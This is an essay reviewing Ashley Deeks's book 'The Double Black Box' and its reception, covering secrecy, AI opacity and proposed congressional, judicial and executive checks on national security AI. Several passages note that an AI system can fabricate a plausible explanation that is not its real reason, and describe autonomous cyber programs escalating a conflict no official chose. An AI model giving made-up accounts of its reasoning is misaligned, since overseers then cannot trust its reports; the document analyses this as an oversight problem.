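# Reviews and Reception of Ashley Deeks's "The Double Black Box"

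## What the book argues and who responded to it

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines democratic oversight of American military and intelligence agencies as they adopt artificial intelligence. These agencies already do much of their work in secret, and AI systems are often hard to understand even for the people who build them. Deeks argues that when an agency uses such systems in secret work, it puts one black box inside another. Congress, the courts and the public already struggle to see what the executive branch is doing, and they will then find it even harder to tell whether it is acting lawfully and well.

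Deeks has worked in the secretive part of government herself. According to *The Double Black Box*, a web feature by the University of Virginia's Miller Center, where she is a senior fellow, she spent ten years in the State Department's legal office, including a posting at the embassy in Baghdad. In 2021 and 2022 she was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. While writing the book, she told alumni of the University of Virginia School of Law that it combined her research on military and intelligence uses of AI with her research on government secrecy in a democracy.

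Oxford University Press published the book in spring 2025. Part I sets out the problem, with chapters on secrecy, algorithms, and the two together. Part II discusses what might be done, starting with the traditional checks on the executive, which are Congress, the courts, and the executive's own lawyers and inspectors general. It then covers the nontraditional checks, which are technology companies, foreign allies, and US states and localities. These can sometimes see and influence secret activity. The last full chapter is about the obstacles to international regulation.

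### Two boxes and four values

Deeks explained the boxes at length to Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview on the podcast of Lawfare, a website about national security law. She calls the outer one the national security black box. Governments have to hide the intelligence sources and technologies they depend on from adversaries, and so they hide them from their own citizens too. Even people inside the box do not see everything. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, recalled having no idea what was happening two feet in front of him. A department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets has no clearance for a counterterrorism operation on the other side of the world.

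Citizens therefore rely on a few insiders to keep watch on their behalf, such as the congressional intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews US intelligence surveillance in secret.

The inner box is the AI black box. A machine learning system learns from data how to get from input to output, instead of following rules that people wrote. Deeks gave alumni of the University of Virginia School of Law a medical example. Programmers show an algorithm 1,000 labeled lung images, 500 with cancer and 500 without. The algorithm finds features that separate the two groups, and the programmers test it on 200 new images. Deeks said such systems can outperform doctors, even though people cannot always tell which features the algorithm used.

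Rozenshtein explained that the system is opaque because what it has learned is spread across a great many internal numbers, and nobody can point to the one that represents "terrorist" in drone footage. The nesting matters because a security clearance opens only the outer box, government secrecy. A senator on the intelligence committee can demand the file on a strike and still not learn why the software singled out a particular man.

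Deeks measures the damage against four standards that she calls public law values: legality, competence, accountability and the duty to justify decisions. An excerpt from the book, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, describes how AI strains them. On legality, an agency lawyer reviewing an operation may need to know whether the government collected the training data without a required warrant. That is hard to trace when government scientists did the training and harder when a contractor did. The lawyer also cannot question an algorithm about what it weighed as she could question a policymaker. Deeks asks readers to imagine that the lawyers who assessed the raid on Osama bin Laden also had to account for AI tools that had found and targeted him. Much of the practical power over such an operation would pass to the engineers, who decide what the system should prioritise and may have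 no legal training.

Competence suffers because fewer officials can judge the tools. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress set up, interviewed officials at various levels who freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks worries that junior staff and engineers will then push tools up to superiors who cannot assess them, while the few people who can will fall into groupthink.

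Deeks coins the phrase "double unaccountability" for the difficulty of working out who is accountable. After a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm helped choose the target, the fault might also lie with whoever supplied the data, built the model or sold it to the government. Officials can also hardly justify a decision when the system behind it does not reveal its reasons.

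Much of Deeks's evidence here is about secrecy, and she extends it to AI. In one of her better examples, which does not involve AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and so misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. She reasons that if officials could misunderstand conventional software, neural networks will make such errors common. That prediction is plausible, but the commission's interviews are closer to direct evidence because they concern what officials knew about AI.

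Rozenshtein asked why Deeks had chosen mostly procedural values, which concern how the government decides rather than what it decides. She replied that in a polarised country, people who will never agree on whether to use AI tools to meddle in a foreign election, or whether to use facial recognition on a group that some call terrorists and others freedom fighters, may still agree that officials should obey the law, do their jobs properly and answer for their choices. She wanted a book with "some traction in reality". Rozenshtein gave the example of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, saying that people may disagree about building it and still want the decision to go through a reasonably open and democratic process.

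Procedure and substance are less separate than that exchange suggests. The legality standard includes the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and so restricts what a government may do, however carefully it decides. The choice also has a drawback, because a secret programme could meet all four standards even though most citizens would reject it if they knew about it, and Deeks's framework gives them no separate ground for objecting.

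### The cyber case

Deeks focuses mainly on what she calls high-risk national security AI, chiefly tools that can lead to someone's death or detention. She also includes tools that hurt nobody directly but could start a conflict, such as autonomous cyber operations, which are her case study.

Deeks's case begins with the claim that the United States and its allies will need to answer some cyberattacks faster than a person can. She made it in a lecture to Carnegie Mellon University, which Handrinos (2026) reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Suppose an agency lets a defensive program strike back without waiting for an operator. A foreign program probes an American network. The American program disables the server the probe came from, and the foreign program responds by hitting something larger. Each step falls within instructions somebody approved months earlier. After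 several rounds, the damage may be serious enough for one government to treat it as an armed attack, though no official on either side chose to begin one. Deeks likens this to a flash crash, the sudden market collapse that trading programs can cause by reacting to one another.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but in this sequence Congress has no time to use it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives the president 48 hours to report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities, and two programs could complete the exchange well before that deadline. Members would have trouble reviewing it even afterwards, because the records would be secret and the officials who testified might be unable to explain why the program responded as it did.

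This scenario is hypothetical, and its likelihood depends on how much freedom governments give such tools, which outsiders cannot see. Deeks told Rozenshtein that she chose it because her research suggested autonomous tools would probably come into use first in cyber operations, and because it shows how quickly Congress can lose its part in a decision to use force. The scenario also explains why Part II relies on rules that bind the executive in advance. Her main proposal there is a framework statute, a law that sets who must approve, report and review a kind of executive action. She would model it on the US law for covert action, an idea she had already explored in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023).

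### The responses

Web and news searches turn up few public reactions to the book: one full-length review, one long interview, a blog post and several university events. They turn up no written symposium and no review in a law, intelligence or international relations journal. General searches miss much of what academic journals publish, so some of these may exist, and more may appear because journals can take years to review a book.

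Faiza Patel co-directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns on civil liberties. Her review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), published by Lawfare on July 18, accepts Deeks's central thesis. She writes that others had already pointed out that secrecy and opaque AI are a bad combination, but that Deeks shows in detail how the combination hinders the people responsible for oversight. Patel's reservations are mostly about the remedies. She thinks several need more detail or more force, doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies they sell to, and wants "even bolder reforms" considered, though she grants that these may be out of reach for now.

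Rozenshtein's interview had appeared nine days earlier. He admires the book and used the hour to test its arguments. He asked whether human officials are really any more transparent than machines, whether congressional hearings can open the AI black box at all or only reduce the secrecy around it, and whether a Congress united against China would slow anything down. He also questioned Deeks's working assumption that artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at nearly every mental task, is not imminent. But he thought the book would matter more as such systems came closer, and Deeks largely agreed.

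Only one response disagrees outright with Deeks's thesis, and it is also the shortest and earliest. Deeks presented the thesis at the Australian National University in July 2024, before the book was published. *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a post on the personal blog Higher Education Whisperer about her talk, calls the situation "not that bad" because engineers can build AI systems that people can ask for the reasons behind a decision.

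The events add names more than arguments:

- **April 8, 2025, Columbia University.** Deeks gave a lunchtime talk, which the Center for Constitutional Governance announced as *Book Talk* (2025) without naming a respondent.
- **October 20, 2025, New York University.** The Reiss Center on Law and Security (2025) billed an online conversation with Beth George, a former acting general counsel of the Defense Department.
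- **November 12, 2025, Harvard University.** Deeks's partner in conversation was the Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr, at an event that the Berkman Klein Center listed as *The Double Black Box*.
- **Spring 2026, Carnegie Mellon University.** Deeks lectured by video link and took questions, with Audrey Kurth Cronin, who directs the university's Institute for Strategy and Technology, as moderator.

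George's view would be especially useful because she ran the legal office that would have to vet many of these systems, but no written account of her side of the conversation has been found. The same is true of Eichensehr, so counting either of them as a supporter or a critic of the book would be a guess. Handrinos's full account of the Carnegie Mellon lecture covers Deeks's views and records no criticism of them.

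Deeks herself previewed the book in *The Double Black Box*, an essay for the legal blog Just Security that looks like an early response but mentions "my forthcoming book". The essay appeared no later than fall 2024, when her law school's magazine quoted it (UVA Lawyer, 2024).

Patel and Rozenshtein praise largely the same things about the book. Patel calls the double black box a useful metaphor, and Rozenshtein built much of his interview around it. Both value Deeks's knowledge of the executive branch's inner workings. Patel singles out the passages on government lawyers and finds the cyber case effective. Rozenshtein counted the material on the executive's internal checks among his favourite parts, though he said he might be biased because he had been one of those checks himself in a junior post. He also loved how practical the book was, with its many specific proposals. Patel credits Deeks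 for solutions that build mostly on existing mechanisms, but she also sees this as a limitation and therefore calls for bolder reforms.

Many of these people know one another well. Deeks is a contributing editor at Lawfare, which published both the interview and the review. Rozenshtein is a senior editor there, and he edited the paper that became part of her chapter on international regulation. She thanked him for it on air. Jack Goldsmith, another Harvard law professor, read a draft and raised the same doubt about artificial general intelligence that Rozenshtein did. Eichensehr and Deeks co-wrote the article "Frictionless Government", and both sit on the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Law. Patel has the most distance, since her organisation challenges national security agencies, but she is on the editorial board of Just Security, where Deeks published her preview.

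None of this is improper, or even unusual in so small a field, and Rozenshtein asked hard questions, but it limits how much his and Patel's agreement with Deeks can prove. Both started from the view that secret executive power needs outside checks, so their acceptance of her diagnosis is weaker support than the same verdict would be from someone who thought the present checks sufficient. Searches found no review by such a person, by a serving intelligence official, or by an engineer who builds these systems for the government.

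## Does AI make the secrecy problem new?

Patel accepts Deeks's diagnosis but does not treat it as new. Patel values the account of how secrecy and opaque AI prevent each overseer from doing its job in practice. Congress is a good example. After a strike goes wrong, members may not know how much autonomy the weapon had or what made it fail. They may also rely on an intelligence report without knowing that analysts used AI to produce it. A committee that does not know AI was involved has no reason to ask about it, so it may never identify the incidents that need investigating.

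Patel does not name the earlier writers who linked secrecy with opaque AI, but Deeks was one of them. Her 2018 *Virginia Law Review* article "Predicting Enemies" discussed algorithms that could help the military decide whom to detain and whom to target. In it, she used the phrase "double black box" to mean an "algorithmic black box" inside the military's "operational black box". Kristen Eichensehr, a former State Department colleague who later appeared with Deeks at Harvard, reviewed the article on November 20, 2019 for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship.

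As Eichensehr recounts it, the article starts with American courts and police departments, which already used algorithms to inform bail, sentencing and parole decisions and to predict who would be involved in violence. Deeks expected the military to adopt similar algorithms and to have more trouble with them. An army early in a war knows much less about the local population than a police department knows about its own city. An algorithm trained for one war may not suit the next, and the people who build it are judging members of a society that is not theirs. Deeks expected some officers to trust bad predictions and others to ignore good ones because nobody could explain them. Eichensehr found all this persuasive. Deeks's remedy was "strategic transparency", which meant that the military would explain publicly when and how it used algorithms. Eichensehr thought this achievable but probably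 not enough.

The book widens an argument Deeks had been making for seven years. It adds the intelligence agencies and covers what other institutions can do if the executive does not open up on its own. In her talk to UVA Law alumni, Deeks said AI would "exacerbate or double" the existing problem, which sounds like a difference of degree.

In that talk, she gives the example that a leaked memo informs the public because anyone who opens the *New York Times* can read it, whereas a leaked algorithm would mean nothing to most readers. This suggests that although disclosure largely solves the problem of an ordinary secret, outsiders could have an opaque model in front of them and still not know what the government was doing. This is the best reason to call the problem new, and it depends on AI really being harder to understand than the officials it assists or replaces.

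### Are people any easier to read?

Rozenshtein doubted that AI makes the secrecy problem new. He said people often give false reasons for what they did, and often don't know the reasons are false. Deeks agreed, but said Congress can call in the Treasury secretary, ask more questions when the answers seem unreasonable, and work its way towards the truth. She thought that might be harder with "a Skynet system in the witness box", but then added "Maybe", as did Rozenshtein.

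They were right to hesitate. Questioning an official works partly because she has signed memos, her colleagues may remember the meeting differently, and she can be punished for lying to Congress. None of this requires her to understand her own mind accurately. Software lacks most of these checks, but testers can rerun it with one fact changed, which they can't do with an official. To find out whether a man's age helped make him a target, for example, they can change his age, leave the rest of the file alone and see whether the output changes.

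Deeks had made a similar point three years earlier in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), a post for the Lieber Institute. She wrote that algorithms might help armed forces reconstruct how they had decided to detain or attack someone and check whether they had decided well. She added that algorithms might lead officers to explain more clearly the reasons for the decisions they make without computers.

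These tests need access to the model and its data, and agencies keep both secret. An inspector with a clearance and a working copy of the system could perhaps learn more from it than from interviewing an analyst, but a member of the public could examine neither the system nor the analyst. Rozenshtein's objection weakens the idea that AI must be harder to oversee than people are, and it implies that government secrecy, the outer box, is more to blame.

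### Would better explanations open the inner box?

Rozenshtein also asked how much of the book depends on AI remaining unexplainable. He had in mind interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, and he mentioned the AI company Anthropic as especially committed to it. In 2024, Tom Worthington, who writes Higher Education Whisperer, had suggested the simpler approach of building systems that people can ask for their reasons.

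Deeks told Rozenshtein that explainability matters to the book, but that many of its concerns would remain even if the inner box became less opaque. She also expected it to stay fairly opaque. She cautioned that she is not a computer scientist, but as she understands it, making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective, and more powerful systems will be even harder to explain. Her other reason was that a system can make up an explanation, which may sound sensible to a person who cannot tell whether it is the real reason the system chose one option over another.

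That is a good reply to Worthington. The reasons a system gives are another output that somebody has to check. Suppose a system flags a truck, and its explanation is that the truck stopped at a known weapons store. An analyst can delete the stop from the data and run the system again. If it still flags the truck, the stop was not needed for the result, and the explanation was at best incomplete.

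It is a weaker reply to Rozenshtein. Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour inside the model, rather than relying on the explanations it gives. If they succeeded, overseers could catch made-up explanations. Deeks's doubts about whether they will succeed are reasonable, but they concern the pace of a technical field, and her legal argument does not settle them.

Deeks was more hopeful in an earlier essay, "The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (Columbia Law Review, 2019), where she suggested that courts could push developers towards systems that people can understand. She gave Rozenshtein the example of an official at the Social Security Administration who cannot say why an algorithm made a recommendation, and a judge who replies that this is not good enough. But she does not expect courts to apply much of this pressure in national security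 cases.

If every AI system came with an explanation that experts could verify, Congress would get a clear account of a cyber exchange, but only after the exchange had finished. Agencies would still keep the account secret, and few legislators would have the training to follow it. Deeks is right that these concerns would remain, but most of them are old problems made worse by speed and technical difficulty. A leaked algorithm would also be more useful than it is now. How new the problem is therefore depends more on the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, than her answer suggests.

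### Could software follow the law better than people do?

Rozenshtein then suggested that a government lawyer might be relieved to work with AI, because lawyers want people to follow rules and cannot see what a human targeter is thinking. With enough data on targeting under the laws of war, developers might train a model that complied at least as well as a human and kept improving. He compared this to Waymo's self-driving cars, which he described as at least ten times safer than human drivers. If one bad crash delays their introduction, he argued, more people die because humans keep driving. Too much caution about military AI might similarly lead to more deaths.

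Scholars were having this argument before the book came out. *Beyond the Ban*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers, divides scholars into "techno-pessimists", who think such weapons will never be able to comply with the law of armed conflict, and "techno-optimists", who think they will and that war may become less violent as a result. Deeks falls somewhere between the two. She told Rozenshtein that the US government makes much the same argument he did when it opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and she called it reasonable. The argument is that a machine does not get tired and has not just seen a friend die. But she thought it would be very hard to build an autonomous system that people could trust to obey the law, and she cited an experiment on speed limits to show why.

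Lisa Shay and two colleagues at West Point ran the experiment with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Samford University. They presented the results at Stanford in April 2013 under the title "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" Each of 52 programmers had to write a program that would detect speeding and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. They all used the same realistic set of speed limits and the same driving speeds, recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. As Deeks described it, one group had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and a third received detailed specifications.

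The commute lasted about an hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. The students had to decide whether several such readings in a row were one offence or many, and whether it mattered how long the speeding lasted. Hills sometimes carried the car over the limit even with the cruise control set to it, which is an argument for some tolerance. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the students said no, though one said she would if she could write in an exception for herself.

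Speed limits are among the most precise laws. One test in the law of armed conflict is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and Deeks is surely right that this would be far harder to write as code. Still, the experiment had no comparison group of police officers, whose ticket counts would probably have varied too. Shay and her colleagues also thought that a careful specification and rigorous testing could reduce the variation, so their results partly show the risk of loose instructions.

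The bigger difficulty is that the students wrote their rules by hand. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the same four researchers, describes automated systems as completely predictable, always reacting to the same input the same way. Rozenshtein was talking about a model that learns from past cases, for which nobody writes down how many seconds of speeding count as an offence.

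Training a model on examples still involves legal choices, because somebody has to label past strikes as lawful or unlawful, and lawyers will disagree about some of them. Training would also make those choices harder to find. A reviewer could find a three-second cutoff in a student's program by reading the code, but a trained model has no such line. The experiment provides good evidence that programmers make legal decisions without noticing, but none that the model would break the law more often than Bob.

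Rozenshtein's comparison with cars also has a weakness. Car crashes are visible, and researchers can count them per mile, but whether a strike was lawful depends on what the commander knew and expected at the time, which is usually secret and often disputed. Worthington wrote that it is not that difficult to test whether an AI weapon is at least as reliable as a human operator. That may be true of hitting the intended object, but to test whether a weapon's strikes would be lawful, the testers first have to agree on which strikes are lawful.

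Deeks's own proposal, in her post for the Lieber Institute, is to train an algorithm on past cases rather than put the law into code. Lawyers and programmers would first choose the facts that matter, such as a detainee's past hostile acts or links to armed groups, and then train the algorithm. It would give a prediction and a level of confidence, and a military lawyer would decide whether the person met the legal test.

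This relies on lawyers and programmers understanding one another, but Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) found in *Code-ifying the Law* that the two groups often do not. The researchers asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool to advise ordinary users, and six teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even these mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not recognise the errors. The participants were students, and they too were writing rules by hand, so the result applies only partly to experienced military lawyers working with trained models.

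Deeks's arrangement has the advantage that a lawyer checks each case at the end. But she recommended it only "until war becomes 'hyperwar'", meaning fighting too fast for people to follow. The cyber exchange in her book is already that fast, so this safeguard would be missing from cyber operations, where she expects autonomous tools to arrive first.

### What if artificial general intelligence is close?

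Finally, Rozenshtein, like Goldsmith, questioned the book's assumption that artificial general intelligence is not imminent. In July 2025 he put the chance that it would arrive within a few years at about 50/50, and said that even some sceptics expected something close to it within ten. AI systems have become much more capable since then, and the assumption is harder to defend in late 2026 than when Deeks made it.

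Deeks said she was no forecaster and had not wanted to predict what a world with general AI would look like. Her other reason came from her argument that the government is under pressure both to act lawfully and coherently and to keep up with other countries building AI tools. She thinks these pressures are roughly in balance while AI remains narrow, but that the balance could shift if an adversary reached general intelligence first.

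If her assumption is wrong, Deeks expects the same problem on a larger scale. The public might soon realise that some government had a generally intelligent system, which would make the outer box slightly less dark, but would not know exactly what the system could do. The agencies that controlled it would gain a great deal of power over those that did not. Congress, short of resources and politically divided, would struggle to regulate it. Deeks thinks several of her remedies would still apply, including a framework statute, pressure from allies, and whistleblowers inside the companies that helped build the system, but she said she wanted to think about it more.

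Deeks's diagnosis is convincing. As a system improves, officials have more reason to follow its advice, and it becomes harder for anyone else to dispute it. Her remedies are less secure because they depend on people who can recognise an abuse and have time to act on it. Neither Deeks nor Rozenshtein considered whether overseers might use such systems themselves. A senator's staff could have one read every classified file on a programme overnight, but they would then be trusting a second system they could not explain.

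## Would the proposed checks by Congress, courts and agencies work?

Deeks starts with Congress because it can legislate, investigate, hold up nominees and withhold money. She told Rozenshtein that Congress can be effective when it uses these powers fully. Her example was the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee documented years of abuses by the intelligence agencies and Congress passed laws to restrict them. But she admitted that this part of the book may be less realistic than she would like.

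### A law modelled on covert action

US law requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and to inform the congressional intelligence committees. Congress wanted to stop officials from starting secret operations that might lead to a conflict without the president's knowledge. Deeks proposes a similar framework statute for very high-risk AI. Several national security agencies and their lawyers would make a recommendation, and the president would have to personally approve the use, notify Congress and keep it informed.

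Suppose Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, wants a program that can attack foreign servers without human approval. Under Deeks's proposed statute, its commander could not turn the program on alone. State Department lawyers could object that it might disable a hospital in a neutral country, the president would have to take responsibility for the risk, and congressional committees would learn that the program existed. That notice would address a problem Patel singled out: members cannot ask about AI they have never heard of. But the president might understand the program no better than the commander does.

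If Congress cannot agree on such a statute, Deeks would settle for mandatory reports. Her Just Security essay lists existing reports that Congress could copy, including those on offensive cyber operations, annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance, and the 48-hour and six-month War Powers reports. A 48-hour notice could not stop the cyber exchange in her case study, but Congress could use it to decide whether the program should stay on.

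Deeks also wants Congress to ban AI from nuclear command and control. This is the only proposal for Congress on Patel's list that rules out a use altogether, so it departs from Deeks's preference for procedure. Patel does not object to it. The difficulty would be in defining the ban's scope. A ban on software that can order a launch is narrow and fairly easy to state. A ban that also covered software for spotting missile launches in satellite data would be much broader, but a false alarm from such software could mislead a president who has only minutes to decide.

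### What would trigger a notice?

Patel thinks reports to Congress would improve on the present situation. Her main objection is that both models, covert action and war powers, depend on separate actions that somebody can identify and report. An AI system that helps run a battlefield may work continuously in the background, and Congress would have to specify which of the system's outputs matter.

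An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to decide when the military should have to notify Congress. A targeting-support tool scans drone footage and intercepted calls around the clock and recommends 4,000 possible targets a day. Analysts look at 300 of them, and commanders approve 12 strikes. If every recommendation required a notice, Congress would receive 120,000 a month and read almost none. A notice for every strike would still mean 360 a month. If the military sent only one notice, when it first deployed the tool, the committees would know the tool existed but not that a commander had later lowered the score a target needs to reach an analyst, or that the supplier had replaced the model.

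The best trigger for a report to Congress is probably a change in how the military uses the tool, such as a new model, a new region, a new kind of target or less human review. Congress could also require monthly totals and a separate notice after any serious error. Covert action law already works somewhat like this, because a finding can cover a programme that runs for years and the president must report significant changes to it. Patel's objection is therefore stronger against the War Powers model, which depends on the moment when forces enter hostilities.

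It still somewhat weakens the case for the covert action model. The executive would decide which changes were significant and would also be responsible for finding errors. If 2 percent of the strikes in the example hit the wrong person, there would be about seven such errors a month, and Congress would hear only about those the military had discovered.

Patel also asks what legislators would do with the information. They could demand the training data, the system's outputs or only an inventory of them, and they might need case studies or simulations to understand how it behaves. She doubts that legislators and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate any of this.

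To address the shortage of expertise, Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which she describes as an in-house think tank, with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. Permanent staff could learn what a good error report looks like and notice when an agency changes how it counts errors. But they would need access to the secret programmes, and the existing intelligence and armed services committees might not want to share it. Without it, the joint committee could teach Congress about AI in general but could not check a particular system.

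### Does any of this reach the inner box?

Rozenshtein's objection to nearly all these measures is that they help with government secrecy but not with the AI black box. Congress can require the president's signature and berate an official in a closed hearing, but the official may truthfully answer that the error rate is low and that nobody knows why the system authorised one missile and not another.

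Deeks conceded that oversight would probably not open the inner box directly, but she described two ways it could help. First, if members of Congress regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials will expect the question and want systems that produce some kind of explanation. Second, Congress could cut off funding until a system reached a set level of accuracy. In her hypothetical case, an official admits that a system found a missile site hidden in the mountains but also caused the military to bomb a village a couple of times.

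The threat to funding is a better check than requiring officials to explain a system to a committee. Officials who only need something to tell the committee may accept a plausible explanation, which a system can make up. A funding condition based on accuracy requires no explanation. Governments approve some medicines based on trials before anyone knows exactly how they work, and Congress could treat a targeting system similarly.

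But Congress would need error figures it could trust, and Deeks herself doubted that the Defense Department would volunteer the story about the village. So her reply works only if someone outside the programme tests the system or investigates its strikes. Congress would also have to be willing to stop a useful weapon, and Rozenshtein doubted that it would be while both parties want to stay ahead of China.

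### The surveillance court

Deeks told Rozenshtein that she does not put much hope in the courts. One of her few exceptions is the FISC, which already works inside the national security black box and whose judges know surveillance well. If the government says AI tools helped it establish probable cause against someone, a judge can ask for more detail without being a technical expert. She also thinks rulings in open court could somewhat influence secret work. For example, a public decision about police use of facial recognition might make an agency's lawyers wonder whether their classified programme complies with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

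In the book, Deeks expects the FISC to require information about a system's training data, parameters and error rates. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress require the government to include this information in its application. That seems wise, because the court depends heavily on what the government tells it, and officials have already misdescribed the National Security Agency's tools to it. The requirement would at least force government lawyers to get the information from engineers before they apply.

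Patel would extend the court's role to Section 702, the part of the surveillance law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications, including their messages to Americans, without individual warrants. The government targeted nearly 300,000 people under it in 2024. The FISC does not approve each target, but it periodically reviews the programme's rules and could review the use of AI at the same time. That review would matter more than reviewing individual applications if agencies use AI mainly to choose targets and search what they have collected, because judges do not review those decisions individually.

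She also wants Congress to require declassification review of important FISC opinions on AI. Congress already requires this for opinions that interpret the law in new or significant ways, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies broke the rules. Patel takes this as evidence that the government can reveal more about secret programmes than people assume. This is one of her strongest points because it rests on something the government has already done.

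### Checks inside the executive

Deeks asks the executive for "radical transparency" about how it intends to use national security AI. The military would explain why it uses algorithms in its decisions, how it keeps those uses consistent with international law and perhaps how it tests data and trains people not to trust a computer too readily. Patel supports the idea and would extend it to the intelligence agencies, but she is not optimistic. Depending on how detailed the explanations are, the public could learn something valuable or get boilerplate. For example, "we test all systems rigorously" would technically answer Deeks's question about testing, but an answer that gave the name of the test, the failure rate and the date would be much harder to fake.

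Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent executive branch body that can see classified information. Patel calls this kind of oversight critical. The PCLOB has already examined airport facial recognition, but she thinks it would need a much wider mission and more resources to cover national security AI. A board also needs members whom the president cannot easily remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the PCLOB's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

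Agency lawyers are already in place, but Deeks worries that they will lose influence to engineers. Rozenshtein asked whether the lawyers would all need master's degrees in computer science. Deeks would rather involve them early, so that developers at the State Department, for example, would talk to a lawyer before building anything. She doubted that this happens now, partly because agencies buy many of their tools from private companies, and lawyers who arrive after the purchase can only do "cleanup duty".

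Deeks also expects power to move towards agencies that use risky AI heavily, such as the Defense Department and the CIA, and away from Treasury, Justice and State. Rozenshtein questioned this, since Treasury, Justice and State do plenty of analysis that AI could help with. Deeks replied that the Defense Department was further along in working out how to buy and use AI, but she called her prediction a hypothesis and said she had no direct evidence for it. If she is right, her remedies become weaker, because they rely on several agencies to review a proposal. This applies to both the framework statute and the interagency process she wants the president to set up even if Congress does nothing. State and Justice, which would lose power, are the departments most likely to raise legal and diplomatic objections.

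Patel wants Congress to strengthen the internal watchdogs by law, setting minimum staffing levels for privacy and civil rights offices, perhaps tying their budgets to the agency's AI spending, and letting them report directly to the committees that oversee the agency. She considers this urgent because the Trump administration has been cutting oversight staff. She is less sure what to do about chief AI officers, who must both promote AI and make sure it is safe. Separating the two jobs would remove the conflict, but the safety officer might then be left out of important decisions.

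### Rules that a president can cancel

Patel's sharpest complaint is that Deeks doesn't say what she thinks of the substantive rules on national security AI, which she writes have come only from the executive. Patel's example is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate" or settle who is accountable for a system that violates the laws of war. Deeks had cited the directive as an example of transparency, but a public directive can still be vague, so Patel has good reason to want her assessment of it.

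President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 also set such rules, and Patel based several suggestions on it. Agencies had to make annual inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and she proposed publishing unclassified summaries of these. Oversight staff also had to write annual reports, with public versions where feasible.

President Trump cancelled the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reported in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the cancelled guidance included a framework that had banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump's memorandum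 contains no equivalent. He gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy with reporting requirements, and gave the Pentagon the same time to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Both were due in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether either has appeared.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials took a milder view than EPIC. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change, because both presidents wanted human commanders to remain accountable. He worried more about whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the executive should not set the limits alone and urged Congress to write the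 accountability rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the coming defence and intelligence bills.

The cancellation of the 2024 memorandum supports Deeks's decision to put a statute first. The memorandum lasted less than twenty months, and its cancellation ended the inventories that Patel hoped to open up. A later Congress could repeal a statute, but a president could not do so alone. In March 2026 Deeks still described her statute as something Congress could pass. According to Handrinos, she expected only small steps unless a major crisis led to larger ones.

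### The Homeland Security inventory

Patel pointed to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as an agency that already published some of what she wanted from others. Federal law requires agencies to list their AI uses and publish the list when practicable. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the president, requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. Most of DHS's AI work is less secret than the CIA's, so it should be easier to disclose than the programmes Deeks worries about most.

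On October 21, 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. They argued that the public could not assess the risks of particular systems from the inventory's entries. Rachel Levinson-Waldman directs the Brennan Center programme that Patel was co-directing when she reviewed the book, so their assessments are not entirely independent. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in February that the inventory contained the required information.

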